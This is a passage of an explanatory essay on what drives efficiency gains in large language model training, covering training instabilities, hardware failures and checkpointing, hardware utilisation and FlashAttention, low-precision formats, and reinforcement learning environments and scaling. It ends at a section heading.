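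In theory, the drift they found should be harmless. AdamW gradually pushes the output scores of all tokens in the same direction, and adding 200 to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers, so scores of 200.1 and 200.4 both become 200 and the model can't tell the tokens apart. Calculating just this layer with 32-bit numbers prevented the failure. Z-loss works by adding

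$$\lambda(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z=\sum_i e^{z_i}$$

to the loss, where $z_i$ are the output scores. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.0001, a drift of 200 would add about 4, more than the whole loss of a good model.

These experiments used models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and deliberately high learning rates. They show that rounding can destroy a run, but not how often this happens in frontier training runs. The risk grows with longer training, and developers now train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

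### Broken chips and lost weeks

Each update combines results from all the chips, so one broken chip can stop thousands. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 466 interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to make major manual repairs only three times, because software handled the rest. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

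Hardware at this scale still fails every few hours, according to *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026). Many fixes are software updates that help only once every machine has them. Vashishtha describes one rollout that stopped after six days because too many machines had restarted badly, though those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them. The rollout took another nine days to finish.

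After a crash, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, which can be very large. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training with the Adam optimiser, or almost 8 TiB for 535 billion parameters. A checkpoint of that model can leave out some of this, such as the gradients, but still takes several terabytes.

How often to save is a trade-off. If a failure happens every $M$ minutes on average, a restart takes $R$ minutes, and each save pauses training for $w$ minutes, then saving every $T$ minutes wastes roughly this share of the cluster's time:

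$$\frac{T/2+R}{M}+\frac{w}{T}$$

The $T/2$ is there because a crash comes, on average, halfway between two saves. At Llama 3's failure rate ($M = 186$), assuming a 10-minute restart and a 12-second pause per save, saving every hour wastes about 22% of the time, every ten minutes about 10%, and every two minutes about 16%.

Bigger clusters fail more often. If each chip were as reliable as Meta's, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour. Under the same assumptions, it would waste more than 40% of its time, mostly on restarts, even if it saved checkpoints at the best interval. Such a cluster needs much faster restarts, or software that removes the broken machine while the others continue. Foreman (2026) devotes about 30 minutes of his lecture for supercomputer users, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, to starting a run and 60 to topics such as failures, checkpoints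 and restarts.

Losing a week of training costs far more than a restart. Marin's run used 768 chips for about 80 days, or $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI coding company Magic, puts the cost of about $1.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP at around $4 million on the same type of chip. At that price, Marin's run would cost about $6 million, and a lost week about $540,000. On 100,000 chips, a lost week would cost roughly $70 million.

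### Bugs that don't stop the run

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model also shows how much compute a silent failure can waste. After fixing the spikes, the team trained the model on a final trillion tokens with a falling learning rate. The model then did well on most benchmarks but strangely badly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The training data accidentally included GSM8K's test questions. That would normally raise the score, but the copies used a different answer format, and the model did much worse with the benchmark's standard prompts. The team's method of shuffling the data also put related documents close together, which shifted the training loss near the end of training, while the loss on separate test text looked normal.

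Marin repeated the whole final stage with better shuffling and different mathematics data, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. The discarded attempt had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, compared with only about 0.02 trillion for the short restarts while trying to fix the spikes. The silent faults never interrupted the run, but they wasted around 50 times as much training as those restarts.

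Short tests can easily miss such bugs. In the month before launching the 535-billion-parameter model, Marin's team used the new hardware as much as possible and looked through many plots by hand. They found that a calculation split across chips sometimes made the measured size of the output matrix collapse. Dial reports that this happened on about one step in 10,000, in about one run in ten. A single 1,000-step test would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the bug, but an affected full run of about 390,000 steps would have hit it about 39 times.

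### Learning the settings from small models

A lab can't try ten learning rates on a run that takes three months. It finds the best settings for a series of small models and fits a formula that predicts the best settings for a large one. Marin's formula for the part of the model that uses Adam is

$$\eta = 0.0876\; D^{-0.346}\, d^{-0.345}\sqrt{B}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $d$ is the vector length and $B$ is the number of tokens per update. Doubling the vector length lowers the learning rate by 21%, and training on ten times as many tokens lowers it by 55%. For the 535-billion-parameter model, it gives about 0.00076.

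Small models can also show how much room for error a setting leaves. In one Marin test, the largest jump in the gradient of the token table was about 6 times the median. Raising that table's learning rate by 20% increased the jump to 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to 700 times. The original setting was close to failure even though it had looked fine, so the team took the table out of Hyperball.

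The same small runs also predict the large run's loss. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. Marin's two previous mixture-of-experts models had finished within 1% of their forecasts, with no loss spikes. A forecast also helps the team detect silent bugs, because a loss that is too high for no obvious reason is grounds to investigate. It can still miss some problems, such as test questions that leak into the training data, because these may hardly affect the average loss.

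Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the big run was going "almost boringly well" by early September, a couple of weeks after launch. Hardware still failed, but the system recovered automatically, and the team hadn't needed to set up a pager to wake engineers at night.

### What the success stories leave out

Several developers report large training runs without serious loss spikes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024 without any unrecoverable spikes or rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint. Moonshot reported no spikes over K2's 15.5 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also reports none for three models, the largest with 400 billion parameters. But Arcee AI describes the loss curve as smooth "once we had stability dialed in", which suggests that the count leaves out some earlier instability.

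Outsiders can check such claims only if developers publish their training logs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university team, released 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs for its six models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish these records.

Small-scale efficiency studies miss nearly all of these failures because they compare the loss of models that finished training, and small models usually finish. Such a study could therefore measure an efficiency gain of about 1x for QK-norm, meaning almost no compute saved, even if a larger run would fail without it. Researchers can reproduce some instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate, as Chen and colleagues did. This helps identify fragile training recipes, but it doesn't measure how much compute a stable recipe saves at full scale.

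Mechanical failures are the easiest to quantify, because a lab can measure the share of time its chips spend on useful work. Outsiders can tell how much work numerical and silent failures waste only when a developer reports what it discarded. Companies rarely describe runs they abandoned, and no one can calculate an average failure rate from successful runs alone.

The risk still affects which designs labs choose. If a new layer makes training 10% more efficient but adds a 9% chance of ending up with no model, the expected benefit is about zero. Dial reasoned similarly that a very different design for Marin's big run would need a larger advantage elsewhere to be worth using, because the evidence that the two earlier models were stable would not apply to it.

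## How much does better use of hardware add?

A training run can waste most of its chips' capacity even if nothing fails. In October 2026 the AI company Reflection announced Beam, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 501 billion parameters. Even when its training was going well, the chips did useful arithmetic at only about a fifth of their peak rate. Better software has sometimes doubled training speed on the same chips.

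### Model FLOP utilisation

The usual measure of hardware use is model FLOP utilisation (MFU). With $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, it is

$$\text{MFU}=\frac{6ND}{\text{chips}\times\text{peak rate}\times\text{seconds}}$$

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives all the numbers needed to calculate MFU. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip can do at most 2,250 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so together they could have done $2.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP in that time. The MFU over the whole period was therefore 12.8%.

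Reflection reports 21% for steady training. After a restart, the chips typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed, which lowers the average to 18%. Because of crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster, only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that the final model kept, a share engineers call goodput. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%, close to the 12.8% above.

Developers don't all count the same arithmetic, so their MFU figures are hard to compare. The formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes the length-dependent part of attention, which Reflection leaves out. That part was only about 2% of the total arithmetic in Beam's pretraining. But when Beam trained on texts of 512,000 tokens, its reported MFU fell to 7.7%, probably partly because the count leaves out that attention arithmetic.

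### Where the rest of the capacity goes

Each chip loses some capacity because the units that multiply matrices cannot start until the numbers arrive from memory. These units are also idle during steps such as normalisation, which do very little arithmetic on each number they fetch.

Chips also have to wait for one another. In Beam's cluster, a chip can send about 900 gigabytes per second to other chips in its rack, but only about 50 to chips in other racks.

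A third loss comes from dividing a large model among chips. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a consecutive set of layers and passes its results to the next group, like an assembly line. The later groups have no work until the first batch reaches them, and the earlier groups run out of work at the end. If $P$ groups process $m$ small batches between updates, the idle share is

$$\frac{P-1}{m+P-1}$$

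With 8 groups of chips, the chips sit idle 47% of the time if there are 8 batches and 18% if there are 32. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) tried many ways of dividing the same models among chips. MFU varied by a factor of up to 3.1, and the ratio of batches to groups explained almost all of the variation.

### Generating text one token at a time

Generating text uses far less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 can do 10,000 trillion FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers and fetch 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte, so the chip can fetch 16 trillion parameters per second. Each parameter needs two FLOP per token, so a chip generating a single text does about 32 trillion FLOP per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

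The remedy is batching, which means processing tokens from many users together so that each parameter is fetched once for all of them. About 300 tokens at a time would be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. An MoE needs many more because each expert sees only some of the tokens. Beam uses 8 of its 256 experts per layer for each token, so it would need about 10,000 tokens. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache reads, since each user has a separate cache. Training mostly avoids the problem because thousands of tokens are available at once.

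Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic capacity. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Beam's small model predicts seven tokens at a time, and each check yields 4.4 tokens on average. This makes generation 1.9 to 3.0 times faster, and the checking rule leaves the large model's token probabilities unchanged.

### FlashAttention

Attention software used to waste a lot of time moving data to and from the chip's main memory. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head computes up to 100 million scores, which standard software wrote to main memory and then read back for the softmax. *FlashAttention* (2022) works on small blocks of keys and values in the chip's fast internal memory and never stores the full set of scores.

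Working in blocks is difficult because softmax divides by a total over all the scores, which isn't available until the last block. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects it. Suppose the first block has scores of 2 and 1. The software subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the numbers small, and gets a total of $e^0+e^{-1}=1.37$. If the next block has a score of 4, the software multiplies the old total, and the output so far, by $e^{2-4}=0.135$. It then adds $e^0=1$ to the total for the new score. The new total, 1.19, is the same as if the software had processed all three scores at once.

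In one test with a GPT-2 model, this cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes. The method does more arithmetic than standard attention because it recomputes scores instead of storing them, but it was still much faster. The output is identical apart from rounding.

Later versions of FlashAttention mostly adapt it to new chips. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) roughly doubled the speed and reached 73% of the peak rate on Nvidia's A100. Small GPT-style models trained up to 2.8 times faster with it than without any version of FlashAttention. On the next chip, the H100, FlashAttention-2 reached only 35%. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), redesigned for the H100, reached 75%. It didn't work on the following generation, Blackwell, because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it relied on, according to PyTorch.

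Blackwell also moved the bottleneck. Nvidia more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but didn't speed up the unit that computes exponentials, which softmax needs. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculate that the two tasks now take 1,024 clock cycles each for a typical block. Their software does both at once, on different blocks. It also computes some of the exponentials with a polynomial, on units that would otherwise be idle. It reaches 71% of the peak rate on the B200 and is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library at the time.

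Nvidia has since adopted many of these techniques and caught up, according to the team's blog post *FlashAttention-4*. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, gained another 7.3% on average. At 71% of the chip's peak speed, the code can become at most 1.4 times faster on the same chip.

### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

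Numbers stored in fewer bits are faster to multiply and move. A Blackwell chip's peak rate is about four times as high with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor.

If the largest number in a block is 12, the factor is 2, and a value of 5 has to become 4 or 6. If the block contains a 120, the factor is 20, and the 5 has to become 0 or 10. Small blocks limit how many numbers such an outlier affects. Many recipes also round at random, so the 5 in the first block is equally likely to become 4 or 6, and the errors tend to cancel out over many updates.

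Shah and colleagues' attention software ran at nearly 1,200 trillion FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers and at 740 trillion with 16-bit numbers. Training whole models in 4-bit is harder. In Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens stayed close to an 8-bit version, with a small gap in loss near the end of training.

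How much 4-bit training raises the loss depends heavily on the recipe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens with ten 4-bit recipes. The final loss was between 0.87% and 6.5% higher than with 16-bit numbers. The best recipe kept the last four blocks in 16-bit. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which trained models on up to a trillion tokens, also found that some layers need higher precision.

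Under the 2020 scaling law, making up for a 0.87% higher loss takes about 19% more compute, while making up for a 6.5% higher loss takes about 3.5 times the compute. If matrix multiplication takes 60% of each training step and becomes four times faster, the whole step becomes only 1.8 times faster. That speedup would more than offset the extra compute needed by the best recipe, which raises loss by 0.87%, but not by the worst, which raises it by 6.5%.

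Converting a finished model to lower precision is easier. Reflection's 4-bit version of Beam scored an average of 0.45 points lower than the 16-bit version across 22 benchmarks. On eight chips, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second, it generated 4.2 times as much text.

### Overlapping communication with computation

MoE models need extra communication because their experts sit on different chips. In each MoE layer, a token's vector travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Beam's vectors have 5,120 numbers, each taking two bytes. With 8 experts per token, that is up to 82 kilobytes sent per token in each layer, and as much received.

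Data transfers within a rack take about 0.18 microseconds, less than the 0.28 microseconds the experts' arithmetic takes at the peak rate. Between racks, the transfers would take 3.3 microseconds, so Reflection kept each layer's experts within one rack.

Even there, communicating and computing one after the other would add about two thirds to the time. Software can hide much of this delay by splitting the batch in two, so that the chips compute one half while the vectors of the other half are travelling. This doesn't change the arithmetic, so it doesn't reduce the model's quality.

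Computation and communication can't overlap properly if the computation takes up the processors that the communication software needs. Beam's normalisation code did this, which delayed the exchange of parameters and gradients between chips. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10%. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes speeding up MoE training by up to 1.71 times on Intel chips, using custom code for the experts and dividing the optimiser's data among the chips in a way that suited MoE.

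MoE models still use chips less efficiently than dense ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of small models, average MFU fell from 35.7% with one expert per layer to 22.0% with 32. The models with 32 experts needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours.

### Long answers in reinforcement learning

Before each update in reinforcement learning, the model has to generate a batch of answers. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes 50% to 80% of the time. The longest 1% of answers are more than ten times as long as the median. If a typical answer takes 3 minutes and the longest takes 40, most of the chips are idle for over half an hour. Adding chips doesn't shorten the wait, because each answer is still generated one token at a time. Dropping the long answers would save time, but they often contain the reasoning the model most needs to learn from.

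Asynchronous training starts the next update once enough answers are ready and lets the others continue. The drawback is that the model changes before a long answer is finished, so a later update is based on the behaviour of an older version. DORA, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions running so that each answer can finish on the version that started it, and limits how old that version can be. Training was up to 2.12 times faster overall than when it waited for every answer, and the model learned equally well.

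Reflection instead loads new parameters while answers are still in progress, so several versions of the model may each write part of the same answer. It used about four to five times as many chips to generate answers as to train on them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that finished answers also go stale while they wait for the trainer. Limiting staleness improved learning on six mathematics benchmarks without losing the time advantage. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale systems still wait for the full batch, so many developers may not have switched to asynchronous training yet.

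### Why compute-equivalent gains leave this out

If Beam's chips had sustained 21% utilization without interruption, pretraining would have taken 13.3 days instead of 21.9. The compute-equivalent gain would be 1 because the FLOP count would be the same, but Reflection would have saved 39% of its chip time, or could have done 1.6 times as much training in the same period. The benefit would count as more compute in a study that measures FLOP, but as an efficiency gain in a study of training costs.

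Counting FLOP can also make a design look better than it is, because developers buy GPU-hours rather than FLOP, as Sarkar and colleagues point out. Their formula predicts that, at a fixed number of FLOP, an MoE's loss falls as it uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. On 512 chips, however, the design with the lowest predicted loss would take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the densest one.

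Higher MFU doesn't always mean lower loss either. For a 20-day training run on 256 chips, the team's method picks a model that runs at 12.4% MFU. Another design would complete 58% more FLOP in the same time but end with a higher loss.

The gains from better utilisation are also limited. A lab at 21% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 4.8 by reaching 100%, and in practice much less. Further gains require faster chips or smaller number formats, which raise peak throughput.

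### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary methods existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices. The field grew quickly only after researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

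Recurrent networks leave much of a graphics chip idle during training, but this doesn't fully explain why they lost to transformers. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers also beat LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, when both used the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), a comparison that ignores idle time. Hardware may also have had an indirect effect, because researchers spent years improving the design that ran well on it.

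Attention was a poor fit for graphics chips until FlashAttention reduced its memory traffic. Nvidia then changed the hardware too. Its B300 computes exponentials, which attention uses, twice as fast as the B200, according to *FLAMIA* (2026). MoE models also fit the hardware poorly, but they succeeded because their gain per FLOP outweighed the lower utilisation.

The essay *What Actually Works* claims that hardware compatibility is a better predictor than small benchmarks of which designs labs adopt. For example, it says that by late 2025 no public attention-free Mamba-type model had more than 7 billion parameters. But those models are also bad at exact recall, so hardware may not be the reason they stayed small. The essay's estimates of how long adoption takes are more useful. It estimates that FlashAttention took about two years to become standard practice and MoE about three.

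Existing software influences design choices. Reflection shortened the keys in Beam's attention heads from 256 numbers to 128, partly because FlashAttention-4 had a fault at the larger size. The shorter keys didn't hurt quality, but a design that needed the larger size would have been at a disadvantage.

Today's chips could keep a better design from being adopted if its advantage were moderate. A network that runs at 2% MFU, where a transformer reaches 20%, needs a tenfold compute-equivalent gain to cost the same to train. With a threefold gain, it would look like a failure to anyone comparing costs, and few people would write faster code for it. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. Nobody knows how well they would have done on other hardware.

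*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion could also be held back by a poor fit with current chips. That seems unlikely, because most text diffusion models use a transformer, which suits those chips. The risk is greater for a design that can't do most of its computation as matrix multiplication. Small experiments that measure loss per FLOP could still reveal such a design's advantage, because slow code doesn't affect that measure.

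## How much comes from reinforcement learning and its environments?

Gains from reinforcement learning show up only in task scores. Small experiments that measure pretraining loss can't detect them, because that loss is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. In the cleanest public comparison, two OpenAI models with the same pretraining loss differ in task scores by about as much as the best models now improve in a year. That gap reflects both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and public data only partly separate their effects.

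### A coding environment

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment consists of a task, a place to act and a way to score the result. Suppose a lab wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. It starts with a repository containing the code of a small calendar program. The task is to resolve a bug report that adding one month to 31 January gives 3 March. The model has tools to read files, edit them and run commands on an isolated virtual computer.

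The scoring uses 63 tests that are hidden from the model. Three fail on the original code because of the bug. The other 60 are older tests that already pass, and they check that the fix doesn't break something else. When the model ends its attempt, software runs all 63 and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the result. Building such an environment is hard because the software being fixed has to install correctly every time, the bug report has to contain enough information, and the tests have to accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one.

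### One training step

The model attempts the task several times. Its attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose it makes four attempts and only the second passes all the tests, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. A widely used method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

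Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $\hat{A}_i$ is called the group-relative advantage. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58.

The optimiser then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it contributed to the result. If the model opened an irrelevant file before it found the bug, that step gets as much credit as the fix. Over thousands of tasks this mostly averages out, since useful steps turn up more often in successful attempts.

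If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups of 16. Very easy tasks waste computation too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports better final results from dropping each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. An environment is therefore useful from when the model starts to succeed occasionally until it succeeds nearly always.

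### GPT-4o against o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its reasoning model o3 in April 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, at roughly equal pretraining loss. The scores come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer. The losses come from OpenAI's own record, which Pachocki published in a post.

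The detailed account in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) shows that the scores are on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's own scores differ slightly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
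| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

On Epoch's scale, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 17 or 18 points instead of 22, which is still large. GPT-4.5 shows the pattern more clearly, because it scored at least 10 points lower than o3 despite having a much lower loss.

The main weakness of the comparison is that o3 may not use the same base model as GPT-4o. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose which base model each reasoning model uses, so outsiders guess from prices and how recent a model's knowledge is. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that o3 was built on GPT-4.1, which scores 137 on Epoch's index, 8 or 9 points above GPT-4o. If that guess is right, only about half of o3's lead over GPT-4o was added after GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1's own lead may come partly from reinforcement learning.

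A better comparison is between GPT-4o and o1, which Redwood Research believes share a base model. Their losses are equal, and o1 scores 12 to 16 points higher, depending on the index and the version of GPT-4o.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. The Claude Sonnet models of June 2024, October 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The larger increase came with the third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering. Other improvements, such as better examples for fine-tuning, could also have contributed, but two companies' models made large gains that don't show up in pretraining loss.

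### How much of the gain is longer reasoning?

GPT-4o starts its answer almost at once, while o1 and o3 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. The index includes the full benefit of this reasoning, because Epoch AI takes each model's best score on each benchmark across all its thinking-effort settings. So the comparison is between a model that uses little computation per question and models that use a lot.

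*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared two OpenAI charts of scores on a mathematics contest, one plotted against reinforcement learning compute and the other against compute used per answer. Scores rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute. Using 100 times as much compute per answer typically raises a score from around 20% to 80%. At half the slope, the same rise would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning also improves models somewhat at a fixed answer length, but too little to drive AI progress.

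The distinction matters because companies pay for training once but pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. But Ord's split understates what reinforcement learning contributes. A base model that writes ten times as much doesn't usually become much more accurate, because it repeats itself or builds on its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning teaches it to check its work and try another approach. The gains from training and from longer reasoning therefore depend on each other, and neither has a fixed share. Labs can also train later models on the best long answers, so some of the spending on reasoning leads to lasting improvement.

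Redwood Research argues the opposite in a post titled *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. One reader of the post proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of running models on tasks is growing faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

Two open Moonshot models built on the same base give a rough idea of how much training for long reasoning adds. Kimi K2 Instruct, from July 2025, scores 140 on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, scores 145. The gain is much smaller than the one from GPT-4o to o1, probably because the Instruct version had already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

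### The acceleration of 2024

If reinforcement learning matters this much, progress should have sped up when labs began to use it heavily. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. At the newer rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals roughly a year of progress.

The timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Scores for models from before 2023 are also very uncertain. But Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

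A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested four measures by fitting several curves to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later results. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the length of task models can complete in tests by the evaluator METR, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast.

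The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that labs haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting. The three measures that did show acceleration concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but the evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

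In a recent note on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace of progress also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist thinks it may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. However, Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so this explanation works only if Anthropic took until late 2025 to scale up the method.

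### What happens with more compute

Reinforcement learning (RL) started as a small part of training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 puts post-training compute at more than 10% of pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that o3's RL had used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining.

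Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting more at the time from post-training than from a larger base model. GPT-5 still scores 150 on the index, 13 points higher.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how such gains grow. They trained models on about 53,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of 1,000 held-out problems that the model solved. This pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

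$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. In some of the team's fits, $B$ was about 2. At that value, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times, so further training on the same problems soon adds little.

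The curve predicts well within one run. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The curve also shows that small tests can mislead, because some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings.

Many of the choices that engineers debate changed only the speed of learning, but a few raised the performance ceiling. In one test, calculating the output layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by removing small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. In the final recipe, however, the same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

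A stronger base model also improved results. An MoE model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the smaller model's result with a sixth of the RL compute. Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining.

The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning as a whole will level off. New environments could raise the ceiling. But the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve is weak evidence about other skills.

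Later work gives mixed support. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games, without any language model. They gave the networks Elo ratings, as in chess, by comparing their scores on the same levels. In Craftax, a survival game, every tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means beating the weaker player about 78% of the time. Forecasts of Elo ratings held for up to 100 times more compute, but forecasts of the raw game score didn't.

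Even so, the team argues that such laws won't exist for every environment. In part of the Craftax range, the best network size fell as compute rose, which they link to a known problem in which learning one skill holds back another. For language models, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such forecasts depends on the training problems and the skill being tested.

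### What environments cost

Developers publish little about how many environments they use. DeepSeek's V3.2 report describes more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for training agents. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. No leading lab has published what it actually spends on them.

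Using an environment also takes a lot of compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the example of tasks that need about an hour and a half of skilled human work. A reasonable guess is that o3 wrote about a million tokens on each. At that length, a group of 16 attempts produces 16 million tokens but only 16 pass-or-fail scores. In pretraining, the same number of tokens would give the model 16 million predictions to learn from. The compute needed grows as labs move to longer tasks, and chips also sit idle while the slowest attempts finish.

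### Does it add abilities or bring them out?

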